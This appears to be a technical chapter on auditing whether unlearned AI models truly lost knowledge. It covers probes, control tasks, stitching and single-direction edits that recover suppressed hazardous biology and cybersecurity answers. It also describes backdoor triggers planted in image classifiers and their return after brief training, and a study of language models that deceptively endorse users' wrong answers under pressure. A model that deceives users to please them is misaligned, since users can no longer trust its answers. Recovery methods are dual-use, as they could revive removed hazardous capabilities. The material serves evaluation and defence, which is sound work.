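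A plain shuffle cannot detect memorized names, because it randomizes the label of each question separately, so nothing the probe memorizes about a name such as Douglas Jardine in one question helps it in another. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this kind of memorizing. They probed language models for parts of speech and, as a control task, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these tags in training, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

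Measuring selectivity can reverse a conclusion drawn from accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

To build the control task for the cricket audit, the auditor can flip a coin for each name among the options and use the result to label every statement ending in that name, in both the fitting and held-out sets. The two tasks should be compared by AUROC because it doesn't depend on the share of true statements, which differs between them. If the real task gives 0.70 and the control task 0.52, selectivity is 0.18, and memorized names explain little of the result. If the control task gives 0.66, memorized names could explain most of the result, and the auditor should look for names that recur across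 the split.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of extracting the information as well as the final accuracy. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender has to transmit the right answers in as few bits as possible. Without any knowledge, each four-option answer takes 2 bits. A probe lowers the cost, because an answer to which it gives probability $p$ takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits. The two parties send the first block of answers at full price, fit a probe on it, use that probe to encode the next block, then refit on everything sent so far. With blocks ending at 20, 50, 100 and 200 questions, written $t_1$ to $t_4$, the total is

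$$L = 2t_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{3}\;\sum_{q=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} -\log_2 p_i(q)$$

where $p_i(q)$ is the probability that the probe fitted on the first $t_i$ questions gives to the right answer of question $q$.

Suppose that on one model the successive probes need an average of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2 bits per answer. The total is $40 + 54 + 75 + 120 = 289$ bits, against 400 without a probe. On a second model they need 2.0, 1.9 and 1.2 bits, totaling 315. The final probes are equally good, but the probes extracted the information from the first model's activations with fewer labels, so the labels themselves are a less likely source of it. Voita and Titov found this measure more stable than accuracy when they varied the probe's settings. The measure requires probabilities, so the auditor has to use logistic regression instead of ridge.

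By the same arithmetic, a high score is especially informative when the probe was fitted on few labels. The answers to 20 questions carry at most 40 bits, while the answers to the 800 held-out questions carry up to 1,600. If a probe fitted on 20 questions gets 60% of the held-out ones right, it cannot have learned all those answers from its labels. Either the answers came from the model's activations, or the probe learned a rule from the labels that was simple enough to fit into 40 bits.

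A probe can score well by using simple rules that don't require the knowledge being tested. A writer of quiz questions may tend to make the right option the most specific one, or may pair an English tour with one English-sounding name and three others. The word count described earlier detects the crudest of these patterns, but a language model's activations encode subtler ones, such as which country a surname comes from or which decade a phrase suggests. Shuffled labels and control tasks can't expose such a rule, because random labels break the link between the pattern and the right answer as well as the link between the knowledge and the right answer. The auditor needs a reference model to measure how high a probe can score with this kind of rule.

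### What a model that never learned the subject scores

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain, so researchers have made this comparison directly. Gao and colleagues trained a classifier from scratch on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. This classifier never predicts the missing class. They then froze its hidden layers and fitted a new linear read-out on all ten classes. This probe recognized 77% of the images from the missing class, compared with 94% for a probe on a network trained on all ten classes. For one class in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the probe did better on the network trained without that class (85%) than on the one trained with it (75%).

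Gao and colleagues explain this by feature transfer. A network that can tell dogs from horses has features for fur, legs and ears, and a new read-out can combine them to recognize cats. Their probe also learned from thousands of labeled images of the missing class, which is more help than a probe would get from 200 cricket questions. Still, the choice of baseline changes the verdict on several unlearning methods. Every method they tested failed when compared with guessing, which would score about 10%, and so did retraining, but only some methods failed against the 77% baseline. Probes on networks treated with two methods that train on random labels scored about 92%, a clear sign of retained information, while NegGrad+, a form of gradient ascent with a retain term, scored 67%.

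Bhattacharjee and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure that they call ProbeGap. The auditor fixes the type of probe in advance and trains several reference models that differ only in their random seeds. If $R_\ell(f)$ is the probe's score at layer $\ell$ of the audited model $f$, and $\bar R_\ell$ is the average score of the reference models at that layer, then

$$\text{ProbeGap}_\ell(f) = \lvert R_\ell(f) - \bar R_\ell\rvert$$

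and the auditor reports it together with the range of the reference scores. The table gives the results for one of their tests, in which the material to forget was the cat class of CIFAR-10. The probe is a read-out refitted on the last hidden layer. The last column keeps the sign that the definition drops.

| Network | Accuracy on cats at the output | Accuracy of the refitted read-out on cats | Difference from the retrained average |
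|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 85.1% | +19.3 points |
| Retrained without cats (5 networks) | 0.0% | 65.8% (64.6% to 67.2%) | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on the other classes | 7.2% | 83.3% | +17.5 points |
| SalUn, which trains selected weights on random labels | 0.0% | 87.6% | +21.8 points |
| Projection edit | 3.3% | 0.0% | −65.8 points |

A probe score above the retrained model's means something different from a score below it. Fine-tuning and SalUn left about as much information about cats as the original had. The projection edit, which deletes the directions in which forgotten and kept images differ most, left far less than retraining would. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count a score far below the retrained level as a failure too, because the network no longer resembles one that never saw the data. Gao and colleagues treat scores below that level as a goal. For a hazardous capability,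 their view is more sensible, because the purpose is to protect the public, not to reproduce a particular training history. But a low score at one layer is poor evidence about the others. On the handwritten digits, a projection edit cut the variance explained by a probe to 1.4% at the edited layer, but a probe one layer later explained 46%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore report every layer.

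The number of reference models limits how small a gap an auditor can detect. If the audited model were just another retrained model, it would score above all five references one time in six. With nineteen references, this would happen one time in twenty. Five references are enough to detect the gap in the table, since the fine-tuned network scored 16 points above the best retrained network, while the scores of the five retrained networks span 2.6 points.

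*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) sets out a more formal rule. They retrain ten networks and resample them 10,000 times to get intervals for how much retrained networks differ. If the audited network falls outside the interval in at least 95% of the resamples, they report a detected inconsistency. If it does so in at most 5%, they report no signature, and anything in between is inconclusive. They apply the rule to overall similarity between activations, but it would also work for probe scores. They stress that falling inside the interval does not prove complete forgetting, because another diagnostic might still find a difference.

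Nobody will retrain a large language model ten times for an audit, so the cricket auditor might have only one reference model. Suppose the main probe answers 44% of the 800 held-out questions correctly on the audited model and 38% on the reference. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. This calculation leaves out the variation between training runs, which the auditor cannot estimate from one reference. The six-point gap would be convincing if retrained language models varied as little as the five image networks, but that is an assumption. If the reference is also weaker in general, the auditor can probe both models on a subject the developer meant to keep, such as tennis, and check whether the gap on cricket is larger than the gap on tennis.

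### A backdoor that vanished only from the outputs

Experiments with backdoors show most clearly that a probe can find something a model's outputs hide. To plant a backdoor, an attacker stamps a small share of the training images with a trigger, such as a white patch in one corner, and relabels them all as the same class. The trained network then assigns that class to any image with the trigger. Because the trigger is artificial, researchers know exactly what the network learned, and they can compare it with a network trained on clean images, which never learned the backdoor.

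Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted backdoors in a CIFAR-10 classifier by altering 1% of its training images with a patch, a faint noise pattern, or a slight warp. They then simulated a defender who had found only a tenth of the altered images. After retraining without that tenth, the attack still succeeded 76% to 100% of the time because the model learned the same trigger from the remaining altered images. This supports the requirement that a reference model must have seen none of the relevant material.

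The defender instead used a projection at one layer to remove the directions separating known stamped images from clean ones. With the better layer for each trigger, this edit cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, so the backdoor was almost gone by any output test.

The probe was a read-out refitted on the layers below the edit. After an edit at the last layer, it restored the attack to 94% for the patch, 100% for the noise and 73% for the warp. The same procedure on a clean network gave 1.5%, 58% and 2.4%. The 58% is a false positive, because the clean network had never been trained on the noise pattern and the read-out learned it from the labelled images used to fit it. The patch and the warp are much stronger evidence that the attack survived the edit, because the clean network scored low on both.

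Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained the edited networks briefly on batches of 120 clean and 8 stamped images. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on validation images.

| Network | Patch | Noise | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the backdoor, before any edit | 94% | 100% | 76% |
| Edited at the last layer | 40% | 9% | 15% |
| The same, after 1 training step | 97% | 100% | 76% |
| Clean network, after 1 step | 1% | 1% | 2% |
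| Edited at a middle layer | 1% | 15% | 6% |
| The same, after 5 steps | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Clean network, after 5 steps | 4% | 88% | 8% |
| Treated with SalUn | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| The same, after 5 steps | 87% | 50% | 6% |

A single step brought the noise trigger back from 9% to 100%, while the clean network stayed at 1%. After the middle-layer edit, five steps did the same for the patch. The warp took ten steps to pass 90% after that edit, and by then the clean network had reached 49%. For the noise trigger, only the first step is very informative, because after five steps the clean network had learned the trigger from scratch. As a further control, the experimenters tried new triggers of the same three types on the edited networks. These worked only 1% to 6% of the time after one step, so the networks had not become easier to attack in general.

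The probe's warning was correct in most of these cases, but not for SalUn. Refitting the read-out on SalUn's networks restored the attack to at least 79% for all three triggers, so the information was still there. Yet after five steps of training, the noise and the warp worked less often on those networks than on a clean network that had never seen them, so the remaining information did not speed up relearning for those two triggers.

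### What probes have found in unlearned language models

There is less probing evidence on language models, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test. *Suppression is not Deletion*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduced CodeUnlearn-Bench, a benchmark for removing harmless knowledge from code models. These models memorize how to call functions in software libraries, and when a library retires a function, developers may want the model to stop suggesting it. The benchmark has six kinds of test, from direct prompts to a probe at each layer. It covers four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent with a retain term and plain fine-tuning, on models with about 7 billion parameters.

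At every checkpoint during unlearning, linear probes could distinguish retired from current usage as well as they could in the original model. This supports the paper's title less than it seems to, because retired and current calls are different text. If the probe reads activations from code that contains the calls, it may be detecting the function's name, which any model given the code will encode. A model that had never seen the library could give the same result, so the result needs to be compared with a reference model's. The benchmark's relearning result is better evidence. A small amount of fine-tuning brought the retired calls back in two model families and for two libraries.

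In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove a behavior rather than a body of knowledge. Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models answered questions correctly when asked neutrally, but endorsed a user's wrong answer when the system prompt told them to please the user. One method they tested trains the model to give the same answer under that pressure as it gives without it. This cut the deception rate from 50% to 2.5% in one model and from 67% to 0.7% in the other.

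They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at every eighth layer, and fitted a logistic probe to tell prompts with the pressure from prompts without it. The probe's accuracy in five-fold cross-validation was 0.99 on the original models and 0.93 to 0.99 after unlearning. But the pressure is an instruction in the prompt, so any model that processes the prompt will represent it, including one that has never deceived anybody. As Tang and Khanna interpret it, the score shows that the models still detect the instruction. It does not show that they retain a disposition to deceive.

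A probe for that disposition would have to predict which questions the model gives in on, and Tang and Khanna tested this too. On the two original models, which had the behavior, the probe reached AUROCs of at most 0.68 and 0.58, so they drew no conclusion from it about the unlearned models. Other auditors should also run every probe on the original model first. If a probe cannot find a capability known to be present, its failure after unlearning is not evidence that the capability was removed.

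The researchers learned more by measuring where the activations moved. At each layer they measured, they defined a direction as the average difference in activations between pressured and neutral prompts. At layer 8, this direction barely changed during unlearning. At layer 56, the pressured prompts' average position along the original direction went from +176 to −171 in one model and from +210 to −126 in the other. Unlearning seems to have left the early detection of pressure intact and added an opposing shift near the final layers. That would explain why ten steps of fine-tuning on examples of deception restored most of the behavior.

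Unlearning doesn't always leave a language model's internals nearly intact. *Unlearning Isn’t Deletion* (2025) compared the activations of two models before and after six unlearning methods, using text, code and mathematics. In some cases the outputs collapsed but the underlying features survived, and the loss could be reversed. In other cases the damage went deeper and could not be reversed. The kind of task and the training settings both affected the outcome, so an auditor can't predict it from the unlearning method alone.

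### Information that the model does not use

A probe score well above the reference level shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may still not use it. A vector of 4,096 numbers contains a lot of information that has no effect on the output.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested how often this happens in *Amnesic Probing*. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property on the activations of BERT, an early language model, and then deleted the direction that the probe had found. For a weight vector $w$, the edited activation is

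$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

"Amnesic Probing" trained a linear probe to read a linguistic property from BERT's activations, then deleted the direction the probe used. It repeated this on the edited activations until no linear probe could read the property. BERT then predicted missing words from what remained. As a control, the paper deleted the same number of random directions.

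Deleting information about parts of speech hurt BERT's predictions much more than the random deletions did. Deleting information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although probes could read it. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the model depended on the information. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence about what a model does.

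The auditor can reply that a removal claim is about what the model contains, so evidence that the model doesn't use the knowledge cannot rebut a finding that it was only suppressed. Unlike the grammatical information in BERT, this knowledge is also of interest to outsiders, who don't need the model to use it. Anyone with the weights and 200 labeled questions can fit the same probe and use it to pick answers, which is enough to disprove a claim that the knowledge can't be read out. However, a probe can only select from options that somebody else has written. An attacker who wants explanations or working procedures needs the model's later layers to use the information again.

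The amnesic method can help with that question if the auditor applies it to the original model. It can't help on the unlearned model, whose answers are already no better than guessing. The auditor deletes the probe's directions from the original and checks whether the model's accuracy on cricket questions falls further than it does after random deletions. If it does, the original model relied on those directions to answer. The auditor can then test whether the same directions still separate right answers from wrong ones better in the unlearned model than in the reference. If they do, the unlearned model still holds information that the original used. A freshly fitted probe can't show that the original used the information it finds.

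A high probe score does not show how easily the model could start using the information again. In the backdoor experiments, the probe found the warp trigger both in the networks edited at the last layer and in those treated with SalUn. One training step made the trigger work again in the networks edited at the last layer. In the SalUn networks, it worked only 38% of the time after ten steps, less often than in a clean network trained the same way. An auditor who finds a high probe score can therefore reject a claim that the information can no longer be read from the model. To test a claim that the capability cannot be recovered, the auditor has to try to recover it.

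## Stitching and other linear edits that put the capability back

An auditor can try to recover a capability without training the model. One way is stitching, which feeds the activations of one model, the donor, into the later layers of another, the receiver. In an audit of unlearning, the donor is usually the original model and the receiver is the unlearned one. If a receiver that unlearned cricket answers cricket questions again once it has the donor's activations, this doesn't show that the receiver had kept the information, because the donor never unlearned cricket and its activations may have supplied the answers.

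### How stitching works

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching for image networks in 2015, and Yamini Bansal and colleagues developed it in 2021. Both groups used it to test whether separately trained networks represent their inputs in compatible ways. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) applies it to pairs of language models in which one is a further-trained version of the other.

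Let $D_{1:l}$ be the donor's first $l$ layers and $R_{l+1:L}$ the receiver's remaining layers, including its output matrix. For an input $x$, a direct stitch computes

$$S_l(x) = R_{l+1:L}\big(D_{1:l}(x)\big)$$

The donor's activations replace the receiver's at every token, including the tokens that the stitched model generates. This requires the two residual streams to have the same width, and each coordinate to mean roughly the same thing in both. An unlearned model and its original usually meet both conditions. Two models trained from different random starting weights do not, so the auditor has to put a fitted linear map between them:

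$$S_l^{A}(x) = R_{l+1:L}\big(A\,D_{1:l}(x) + c\big)$$

Both models stay frozen while the auditor fits the matrix $A$ and the vector $c$. One option is to train them until the stitched model gives the right answers. Another is to run both models on the same inputs and choose the map that brings the donor's activations $h_D$ closest to the receiver's activations $h_R$:

$$\min_{A,c}\ \sum_i \big\lVert A\,h_D(x_i) + c - h_R(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

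For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the map has about 16.8 million parameters, while a linear probe has 4,097. A map trained on correct answers can therefore learn far more of the task from its training data than a probe.

In a broader criticism published in 2025, Smith and colleagues found that they could successfully stitch networks trained on entirely different tasks, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. To see why, suppose the donor sorts sounds into ten types and the receiver sorts images into ten digits. The donor's activations form ten clusters, and a linear map can generally send ten cluster centers to any ten places, provided the donor has at least nine dimensions. If the auditor pairs each digit with one type of sound, the stitched network will name the right digit every time, although the donor has never seen an image. High accuracy after stitching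 therefore shows that the receiver can use the donor's activations, but not that the two networks hold the same information.

A direct stitch doesn't require fitting a map, so this criticism doesn't apply to it. But we still can't tell which of the two models the answer came from.

### Three unlearned versions of one model

Sharma and Trivedi used the original zephyr-7b-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, as the donor. The receivers were three public versions of it, each trained by a different developer to unlearn hazardous biology. One was made with RMU, one with SimNPO (a simplified form of NPO), and one with ELM (a method for erasing a whole concept). RMU changed only layers 6 to 8 and ELM only layers 5 to 8, while SimNPO changed the entire network.

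Sharma and Trivedi first tested stitches across the layers on 100 questions from WMDP-bio, the biology part of WMDP, taking the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's choice. They then repeated the most important stitches on all 1,273 questions. The original model scores 65.0% on the full set.

| Unlearned version | Accuracy before stitching | Layer of the stitch | Accuracy after stitching |
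|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 30.3% | 6 | 63.2% |
| RMU | 30.3% | 7 | 65.8% |
| ELM | 24.2% | 7 | 62.5% |
| SimNPO | 46.0% | 14 | 65.4% |

The three versions recovered differently in the sweep. RMU's accuracy jumped to the original model's level at layer 6. ELM's rose gradually and recovered only after the stitch had replaced almost all the edited layers. SimNPO's climbed to the original's level between layers 11 and 13 and stayed there. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed, so stitching had not just made the models better at answering questions in general.

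For two of the three methods, RMU and ELM, these results are weaker evidence that the knowledge was hidden than they appear, because the stitched model is almost entirely the original model. After a stitch at layer 7, layers 1 to 7 come from the donor, and RMU never changed layers 9 to 32, so layer 8 is the only altered layer left. A stitch at layer 8 would rebuild the original exactly and restore its score whatever RMU had done.

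Sharma and Trivedi also swapped layers individually. Putting a single original layer back into the RMU version raised its accuracy to 63% for layer 6, 62% for layer 7 and 47% for layer 8. The original model stayed at 64% to 66% when it received one RMU layer, and fell to 30% only when it received all three. ELM was similar, except that it needed two original layers back to reach 60% or more. SimNPO's change was spread over eight to ten layers. Restoring one original layer raised its accuracy to 55% at best, and reliably reaching 62% to 64% took eight consecutive layers.

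Unlike the stitch, the swaps show that neither RMU's edit to layer 6 nor its edit to layer 7 destroyed anything the rest of the network couldn't replace, since the model recovers when either layer is original. The edited layers seem to suppress the knowledge together. However, each swap puts original weights back into the model, so it is not a clean test of what the unlearned model holds by itself.

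### Whose question does the stitched model answer?

To find out where the recovered answers came from, Sharma and Trivedi gave the donor and the receiver the same questions but reordered the donor's options so that the right answer had a different letter.

Suppose the question is who captained England in the Bodyline series, and Douglas Jardine is option A in the receiver's version but option C in the donor's. The auditor runs the donor on its version, copies the donor's activations into the receiver, and lets the receiver finish. The receiver should choose A if its answer depends on its own processing of the question, and C if it depends on the donor's activations.

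The stitched models chose the donor's letter. The table gives their accuracy on the biology questions by each answer key.

| Unlearned version | Layer of the stitch | Right by the donor's version | Right by the receiver's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 6 | 60.6% | 12.6% |
| RMU | 7 | 63.8% | 11.8% |
| ELM | 7 | 62.5% | 12.0% |
| SimNPO | 14 | 64.0% | 11.0% |

The scores in the last column are about what they would be if the receiver's version had no influence. RMU stitched at layer 6 picks the donor's right letter 60.6% of the time, which leaves 39.4% for the other three letters. An even split would give each of them 13.1%, close to the 12.6% observed.

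The formula for the direct stitch explains why. If the donor reads $x'$ while the receiver reads $x$, the stitched model computes

$$S_l(x, x') = R_{l+1:L}\big(D_{1:l}(x')\big)$$

and $x$ has dropped out. The stitch overwrites everything that the receiver computed in its first $l$ layers, at every token, so the output cannot depend on how the unlearned model reads the question. Yet this is the part of the network where RMU and ELM did their work. The recovered score says almost nothing about it.

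Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the donor's activations supplied the answer. An auditor who took the 63% as a measure of what the RMU version knew would have counted the donor's knowledge as the receiver's. The same error could produce a false positive for a receiver built on the same base model as the donor but never trained on cricket. If the two were stitched at the last layer, the receiver would contribute only its output matrix. As long as that matrix could still decode the donor's vectors, the stitched model would score as well on cricket as the donor, and the auditor would wrongly report that the receiver had retained knowledge of cricket.

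When the models are stitched at an earlier layer, the receiver does more of the computation, and shuffling the options cannot show how the computation is divided between the two models. The donor may have computed the answer by layer 6, or it may have passed on only a clean encoding of the question, which the receiver's later layers then answered from their own weights. The stitched model would choose the donor's letter in both cases.

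A further experiment favors the second explanation for RMU and ELM. Sharma and Trivedi stitched only the last token or the last five tokens and kept the receiver's own activations elsewhere. Accuracy stayed at the unlearned level, at 29% to 31% for RMU and 24% for ELM. So at layers 6 and 7, the donor's activations did not yet contain a usable answer at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its choice. The later layers of the RMU version, which RMU left unchanged, probably did much of the recall. For SimNPO, which they stitched later in the network, stitching five tokens raised accuracy from 46% to 52%.

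A stitch therefore needs its own reference model. The auditor would put the same donor's activations into the same layer of a model that never learned the subject, then compare the scores. If the audited cricket model reaches 63% and the reference reaches 61%, the audited model has done about as well as a model with no knowledge of cricket. If the reference reaches only 35%, the audited model's later layers must have contributed some cricket knowledge of their own. This experiment lacks that comparison because all three receivers were unlearned versions of the donor. The best available reference would be a checkpoint saved before training included the material, because its coordinates should still roughly match the donor's.

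The need for a donor also limits how well stitching can measure risk. Anyone who has the original model can ask it the questions directly and doesn't need a stitched one. When a developer has filtered the training data, outsiders usually have no donor. Moonshot, for example, trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data cuts but announced the release of only the filtered one.

### Turning the stitch around

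The auditor can also make the unlearned model the donor and the original the receiver. The activations then come from the model under audit, and a linear map can't add information about an image that the activations lack. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a measure of this kind on small image classifiers. They fitted one linear map from each audited network's hidden features to the original's, and measured how well they could recover the forgotten class that way.

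The test covered 14 ways of making a network forget the digit 3, each compared with five networks retrained without it. It also compared the linear map with other probes, including a refitted last layer. The refitted layer shows whether somebody with labeled 3s could teach the network to recognize them. The linear map back to the original network's features shows whether the original's arrangement for 3s is still there, up to a linear change of coordinates.

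Almost every method reduced output accuracy on the digit to 0.6% or less, so that test could not rank them. The methods differed clearly on the internal measures when the retrained networks were the baseline.

| Treatment | Accuracy on 3s at the output | Internal measures compared with the retrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the output unit for 3 | 0% | Unchanged from the original network |
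| Gradient-based unlearning | Near zero for almost all methods | A refitted last layer relearns the digit better than on retrained networks |
| Projection edits | Near zero for almost all methods | Below the retrained networks |

None of the approximate methods matched the retrained networks on every measure. Results from the linear map have to be compared with the retrained baseline, just as results from a refitted layer do, because both can use features that a network learned from the other digits.

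Reversing the stitch still leaves some doubt, because the receiver's last layer can already recognize a 3. A map fitted on images of 3s may learn to turn some accidental feature of those images into activations that the layer classifies as a 3. Smith and colleagues identified this weakness, and held-out images cannot reveal it if they share the feature. But it should affect retrained networks about equally, so the difference from their scores is still informative.

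### What the unlearned models hold without a donor

Sharma and Trivedi then looked for knowledge in the three unlearned models without using the original model's activations. They fitted a letter probe and a per-option probe on each model's own residual stream. Probes fitted on shuffled labels scored 23% to 28%.

| Model | Accuracy at the output | Letter probe | Per-option probe |
|---|---|---|---|
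| Original | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| RMU | 30% | 33% | 48% |
| ELM | 24% | 32% | 51% |
| SimNPO | 46% | 53% | 59% |

How much of the capability seems to survive RMU and ELM depends on the probe. On the original model, the letter probe is slightly better than the per-option probe. On the RMU version, the letter probe keeps only about a fifth of its lead over guessing, which agrees with the near-chance result that RMU's developers reported from the same kind of probe. The per-option probe keeps about three fifths. On the ELM version, the letter probe keeps roughly a sixth and the per-option probe roughly two thirds. An auditor who used only the letter probe would probably have reported, wrongly on this evidence, that little of the capability was left.

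The likely reason is that these methods mainly disrupt the link between an answer and its letter, which the per-option probe does not need. This is a stronger reason to judge each option separately than the fact that doing so requires fewer labels.

Nobody has measured how a per-option probe scores on a model that was never trained on the biology. Clues in the wording of the questions might let it reach 35% or 40% on such a model. Those clues alone probably don't explain the scores of 48% and 51%.

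Sharma and Trivedi also changed each model's activations by a single fixed direction at one layer and retested the models on 891 held-out questions. For RMU and ELM, they removed a direction computed from the unlearned model alone. This raised the RMU model's score from 31.0% to 48.9% and the ELM model's from 24.1% to 39.4%. MMLU scores rose by about one point for RMU and two for ELM. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on either test.

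A fixed direction avoids the problem with the stitch. The same vector applies to every question, so it cannot carry the answer to any particular one. At most it could make the model favor one letter, which would score about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly. Any accuracy regained above that has to come from the receiver's own weights and how it processes the question.

This holds even when the auditor uses the original model to find the direction. Adding twice the average difference between the original model's activations and the unlearned model's brought the RMU version to 55.2%. Adding the difference just once brought the SimNPO version from 44.7% to 59.8%, but its MMLU score also rose by six points, so part of that gain may come from a general repair of the model.

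On RMU, the one-direction edits and the per-option probe give similar results (49% and 48%). On ELM, the probe scores higher (51%) than the edited model (39%), as expected if a probe detects information that the model's later layers can't easily use. Auditors also have reason to run both tests because a failed edit might mean only that one direction was not enough to undo that particular unlearning method.

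Recovered accuracy can also overstate how much hazardous knowledge remains. RMU scrambles everything the model computes on biology text, including the ordinary reading skills that help rule out absurd options. An edit that undoes the scrambling restores those skills along with any specialist knowledge, so part of the rise from 31% to 49% could come from educated guesses that require no specialist knowledge.

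### One direction, tested again

Researchers first tried removing a single direction from this RMU version of zephyr-7b-beta in 2024. They suspected that RMU's random vector was overwhelming the rest of the residual stream on hazardous text. Removing the direction made the model's text coherent again and recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy on WMDP-bio and 45% on the cybersecurity questions. Most of RMU's effect on the biology score was thus a kind of noise that masked knowledge the model still had. The remaining loss could mean that RMU had removed some knowledge or that removing one direction had not undone all of the damage.

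*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that methods adapted to an unlearned model could recover most of the capabilities it had supposedly lost. *Red Teaming LLM Unlearning* reports that a linear shift of the activations, made without access to the original model, also reversed LUNAR, a method that redirects forgotten subjects toward "I don't know" answers.

*Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* repeated the 2024 test on a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and extended it to six unlearned versions. The original model scores 73.2% on WMDP-bio. The table gives the best result found for each version that recovered. ILU-RMU is a variant of RMU, and IDK-AP trains the model to say it doesn't know.

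| Unlearned version | Share of the lost accuracy recovered | Accuracy before the edit | Best accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9% | 42.1% |

The other two versions, one treated with gradient difference and the other with an ILU variant of NPO, showed no confirmed recovery. MMLU scores stayed flat, and neither random directions nor a matched control direction recovered much. The experimenter tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method on each of the four versions not based on RMU and reported the best. Reporting the best result tends to inflate small effects, such as the seven points for IDK-AP, but could hardly produce the 30 points for NPO.

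The replication also tested whether unlearning might just be ordinary refusal. In the ILU-RMU version, removing a direction that controlled refusals eliminated them but did not restore the biology capability. The 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points. The suppression in that model is evidently separate from its refusals, so an auditor who tested only for refusal would have wrongly reported that there was none.

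The most useful part of the replication is its check of the models' explanations for their answers. For questions where the edit had changed the model's answer to the correct one, the experimenter checked whether the explanation supported the new answer. It did in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In most of the others, the explanation contradicted the chosen answer or made no sense. In the rest, the model gave the right letter without any reasoning to support it.

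For comparison, the replication also looked at questions that the unlearned models had answered correctly both before and after the edit. On these, the explanation supported the answer in 63% of cases for RMU and 60% for ILU-RMU. Contradictory explanations were about as common as among the recovered answers, whereas the original Llama gave them in only 6.7% of cases. Much of the incoherence is therefore general to the unlearned models and not specific to the recovered answers. The samples were small, but they suggest that a recovered multiple-choice score overstates what the model could explain. In the most extreme case, NPO's score rose by 30 points, yet the model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt.

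If a model can still pick out right answers, it has kept some information, which disproves a claim that none remains. But picking out right answers may not show that someone can recover the capability, so auditors testing that claim should read free-text answers as well as score multiple-choice ones. This is easier with harmless stand-in subjects because auditors can publish the answers.

### Anthropic's study of 23 unlearned models

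The largest comparison so far is Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP to find out how each family of methods lowers the score and whether the facts remain. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge.

The study covered 23 unlearned models and a test of 1,987 questions, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. The researchers dropped the answer letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still came first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of the unlearned models had scored close to 25% on the usual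 letter test.

This comparison needs only output probabilities, yet it contradicted the letter test in more than half the models. Outputs can prove that a model still knows something, though not that it has forgotten it, and the usual benchmark format misses much of this evidence. An auditor should score the answer texts before examining activations. As with the per-option probe, the improvement comes from no longer requiring the model to answer with a letter.

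Some of the 14 models may not have retained the knowledge. Restricting the test to questions that the original model got right favors easy ones, including some that a person could answer by elimination, so a model that never learned any security would also score above 25%. The study's threshold of more than half leaves some room for this, but how much depends on a reference score that the report does not mention. The other nine models may still have the knowledge in a form that is harder to recover.

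The researchers found two mechanisms. In one group of models, security text acts like a backdoor trigger and sets off a disturbance that scrambles the model's later computation. The methods that look most successful on the letter test produce models in this group. In the other group, which includes models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the right answer seems to form partway through the network and is then suppressed near the output. Neurons that are active on all kinds of text become 3 to 50 times as active as before, and with TAR they become hundreds of times as active.

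The clearest result came from models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. Unlearning had shifted these models' activations on security questions in a common direction. Removing that one direction raised the share of questions on which the models ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. One direction cannot contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so most of the recovered answers must have come from the unlearned models.

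The headline finding is harder to interpret. In several models with about 460,000 neurons each, the researchers returned a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. This shows that a very small change can hide an answer. But the restored state comes from the original model, as the activations in a stitch do. If the researchers copied each neuron's activity from the original's run on the same question, a few dozen numbers would be more than enough to convey one choice among four, which takes only two bits. If they restored fixed weights instead, the neurons could not carry a separate answer to each question, and the result would be much stronger evidence that the model had kept the knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi's shuffled options would help distinguish these cases. With copied activity, the recovered answer could match the version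 of the question given to the original model, whereas with fixed weights the unlearned model would answer the version it was given.

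## Few-shot fine-tuning as a recovery test

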